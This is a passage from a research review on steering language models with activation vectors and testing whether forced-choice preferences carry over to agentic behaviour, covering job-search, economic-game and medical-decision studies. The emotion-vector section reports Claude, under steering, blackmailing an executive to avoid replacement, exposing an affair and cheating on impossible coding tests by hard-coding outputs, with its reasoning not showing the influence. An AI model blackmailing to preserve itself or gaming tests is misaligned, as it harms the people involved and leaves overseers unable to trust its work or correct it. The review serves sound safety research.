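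For the job search, Cook and colleagues used new vectors, one for patience and one for risk tolerance, so the experiment doesn't show how a single vector performs in both settings. Each prompt also asks for only one decision. It describes an unemployed worker who receives a daily benefit b and has one job offer at wage w. The model accepts or rejects the offer, and the experiment doesn't simulate the days that follow. The task therefore tests how a model reasons about later steps without requiring it to act over several of them.

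To measure patience, the researchers asked about many wages and looked for the threshold w* above which the model accepted. They then solved for the discount factor δ that would make this threshold the right one:

w*/(1 − δ) = b + δE[V(w′)]

The left side is the value of taking the job permanently, and the right side is the value of collecting the benefit today and seeing another offer w′ tomorrow. A δ of 0.8 means the model values income tomorrow at 80% of the same income today.

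Larger models usually had a clear threshold, but the patience it implied was unstable. Average estimates of δ mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.8. For nearly every model, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 across different wages, benefits and risks, even when the wording stayed the same. A stable preference would give roughly the same δ each time. In seven of eight models, the threshold also did not respond significantly to the daily chance of dying, which should matter a lot to someone deciding whether to wait.

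Steering with the risk vector moved Phi 4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, across a wide range of patience, up to a δ of about 0.85. It had no effect on Gemma 3 at any strength. Neither the patience vector nor the risk vector worked clearly better than the other.

Cook and colleagues conclude that preferences become less coherent and harder to steer as tasks grow more complex. That may be true, but the vectors and instructions also changed between tasks. The job-search prompt tells the model to maximise its lifetime income, whereas the first-person dictator prompt only asks what it chooses. A stated goal can change a model's choices a lot. Mistral Small 3.2 offered about 51% of the pot when the prompt cast it as the player, but about 6% when the prompt asked it to help the player get as many points as possible. Patience may have been hard to steer because the job-search prompt had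 already given the model a goal.

Gemma 3 had a clear threshold in nearly every experiment, so incoherence can't explain its resistance. Gilg and colleagues could also reverse this model's choices between tasks with the preference vector. The risk vector may have been a poor one for Gemma 3. Cook and colleagues suspect that models represent some preferences too diffusely for a single control vector to capture.

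### Emotion vectors in choices and in conduct

The closest example of one set of directions changing both a model's forced choices and its behavior as an agent comes from Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

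They then asked Claude which of two activities it would prefer, covering every pairing of 64 activities in both orders. The activities ranged from explaining science to helping with fraud. Using the Elo rating system from chess, they converted Claude's choices into a score for each activity. They also measured the activation of the emotion vectors on prompts that mentioned one activity at a time. An activity's Elo score had a correlation of 0.71 with the activation of the "blissful" vector and −0.74 with that of the "hostile" vector.

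To test for a causal effect, Sofroniew and colleagues steered the tokens of half the activities and left the other half alone. They also steered Claude in two agentic settings. In the first, Claude plays an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In the second, Claude writes code for tests that it can't pass without cheating, and it can admit this or cheat, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. Steering strengths in the table are fractions of the activations' average size.

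| Setting | Steering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two activities | Towards "blissful" on an activity's tokens, strength 0.5 | Score rises by 212 points |
| Choice between two activities | Towards "hostile" on an activity's tokens, strength 0.5 | Score falls by 303 points |
| Email assistant | None | Blackmail in 22% of runs |
| Email assistant | Towards "desperate", strength 0.05 | Blackmail in 72% |
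| Email assistant | Away from "calm", strength 0.05 | Blackmail in 66% |
| Email assistant | Towards "calm" or away from "desperate", strength 0.05 | Blackmail in 0% |
| Impossible coding tasks | "Desperate", from −0.1 to +0.1 | Cheating rises from about 5% to 70% |
| Impossible coding tasks | "Calm", from −0.1 to +0.1 | Cheating falls from about 65% to 10% |

On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points would make an activity win about 77% of the time against one that had been its equal. The effect is real but small relative to the range of the 64 activities, which spanned more than 2,300 points. Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering closely tracked each vector's original correlation with preference (r = 0.85). Steering worked only in the middle layers, although the correlation with preference was about the same at every depth. In Gemma, the layers where a probe predicts choices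 similarly differ from those where steering changes them.

The steering on the activities was very strong, though. Without it, Claude refused to describe what it is like to defraud elderly people. With the "blissful" vector at a strength of 0.3, Claude called fraud delightful, and at 0.5 it wrote about brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the change in Elo scores may therefore come from Claude losing track of what the activity was. That can't be the whole explanation, because general confusion would not make the effects of 35 different vectors match their correlations so closely.

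The agentic results needed much weaker steering and are strong evidence that a direction can change behaviour over many steps. In the coding tasks, Claude ran tests, saw them fail and tried again, and the steering kept working throughout. On one task, steering towards "desperate" raised the rate of cheating from 30% to 100%, yet Claude's written reasoning in the example transcript shows no clear sign of desperation. Reading an agent's reasoning may therefore not reveal that a direction is influencing it. In one unsteered run, the activation of the "desperate" vector rose as the tests kept failing and dropped after Claude found a way to cheat.

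These results don't settle whether a utility direction would do the same. The emotion vectors came from stories, and even the "blissful" reading accounts for only about half of the variation in Elo scores. More importantly, the vectors that shift preferences may not be the ones that shift conduct. Preference depends largely on how pleasant an emotion is, since an emotion's rated pleasantness correlated at 0.76 with how well its vector tracked preference. Blackmail doesn't show this pattern, because steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made it less common. Comparing each vector's effect on Elo scores with its effect on blackmail would show whether the two effects are related.

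The steering also differed. In the forced choices, the researchers steered the tokens of particular activities, which can favour one option over another. In the agentic settings, they steered throughout the run, which changes the agent's overall state. A desperate agent might become more willing to take any drastic action without valuing blackmail more than before. The two experiments also used slightly different models. For the blackmail scenario, the researchers steered an earlier snapshot of Claude because the released version too often recognised the scenario as a test.

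Counting only one type of action can be misleading when a model is steered towards anger. Blackmail became more common with weak steering towards "angry", peaked at a strength of 0.025 and then declined. At 0.1, Claude exposed the affair to the whole company instead of using it for blackmail. The falling rate of blackmail might look like a fading effect, even though the agent's conduct was getting more extreme.

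### Strategic games and medical decisions

Behavioural studies give another reason to doubt that simple choices reveal how an agent will act. The October 2026 study *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* compares preferences from 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks with play in three games. Players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund in one game, whether to pay towards averting a common disaster in another, and how much to take from a resource that can run out in the third. In all three, players must weigh their own payoff against other people's payoffs, equality and the environment.

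Preferences from the separate tasks did not consistently predict play in the games. Yet a model of behaviour fitted in one game kept some of its predictive power in the others, so the language models' play was not arbitrary. This may mean that preferences depend on the format, but there are other explanations. A player that cares about the group may still contribute nothing if it expects its partner to do the same. The fitted models also include habits, such as repeating the last action or looking only one step ahead, which may explain some of the predictive power that carried over between games. The prompts also assigned the language models 24 different sets of priorities, so the study is mostly about how well they act on preferences they were given.

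In May 2026, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, looked at medical decisions under uncertainty. They gave models a patient's details and asked, in separate prompts, for the probability of an illness and for a decision: diagnose it, rule it out or defer. From the decisions and probabilities, they worked out how the model must be weighing its possible mistakes. If we leave deferral aside, a consistent decision-maker diagnoses the illness when

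p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

where p is the probability of illness, c_FP is the cost of a false alarm and c_FN is the cost of a missed case. If a missed case costs four times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 20%.

Yamin and colleagues also asked the models to state these costs directly. Across four diagnostic problems, the costs inferred from decisions described the models' actions substantially better than the stated costs did. This is partly expected, because the inferred costs came from decisions of the same kind. Utilities fitted to forced choices fall somewhere between stated and inferred costs. They come from choices, not self-description, but in Mazeika and colleagues' work the models chose between described outcomes and did not have to act under uncertainty.

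The formula also implies that an agent can change its decision because its utilities have changed or because its estimate of p has, which makes steering experiments harder to interpret. The preference vector separates true statements from false ones in Gemma, so steering a sentence such as "the test will probably pass" might change the agent's estimate of p as well as its utilities. Researchers could check this by asking the steered model for its probabilities, as Yamin and colleagues did with unsteered models.

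Every model in this study struggled to apply costs that the prompt specified, which also complicates using explicit instructions as a control in a transfer test. When even instructions work poorly, a null result from steering provides little evidence about the direction.

### The search for steered agents with tools

A search for newer work found no study that steers a tool-using agent with a direction fitted on forced choices. Researchers have steered such agents with directions from task rewards, emotional stories and example requests for particular tools. *Value Leakage* reports that preferences affect coding and payment agents without any steering.

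*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) tests steering only in forced choice. Its "agents" are simulated people who answer one question at a time and have no tools. Fan, Murugan and colleagues trained probes on examples of risk-taking and altruistic behaviour and used them to steer Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. In one task, the model chose between 50 tokens for certain and an even chance of winning a different amount or nothing. In another, it accepted or rejected a share of 100 tokens. Steering often changed behaviour more than a simple prompt did, although better prompts narrowed the gap.
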